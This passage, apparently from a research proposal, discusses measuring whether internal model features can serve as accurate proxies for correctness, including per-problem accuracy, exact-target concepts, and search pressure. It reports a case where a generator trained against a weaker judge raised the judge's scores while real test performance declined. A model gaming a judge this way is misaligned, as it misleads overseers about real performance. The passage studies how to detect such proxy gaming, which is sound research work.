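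Accuracy also has to be measured among solutions to the same problem. A feature that is active for easy problems correlates with correctness overall, because easy problems have more correct solutions. But it gives every solution to a given problem about the same score, so it can't help choose between them. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 chatbot prompts in which a similar effect made a judge look much better at choosing answers than it was.

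This comparison, too, needs more than one concept. Other concepts with exact targets include whether a program finishes without an error, whether a list is in order, and what remainder a number leaves when divided by 7. *Convergent Evolution*, a paper on how language models represent numbers, reports that many models learn similar periodic features for numbers, but only some training setups produce features from which a linear classifier can recover the remainder. A number feature can therefore appear in many models without being accurate enough to serve as a proxy, which is another reason to measure accuracy separately from how widely a feature is shared.

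Best-of-K would again be the mild search. For a stronger search, the experimenter could use reinforcement learning to train the generator to raise the feature's activation, recording both the activation and the exact target throughout. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows why both are needed. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems, with another language model judging the programs. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's scores kept rising while performance on the tests peaked early and then declined. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final test score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 from training on the tests themselves. The paper reports only one training run per judge, so the reinforcement-learning version of the experiment would also need several generators and seeds.
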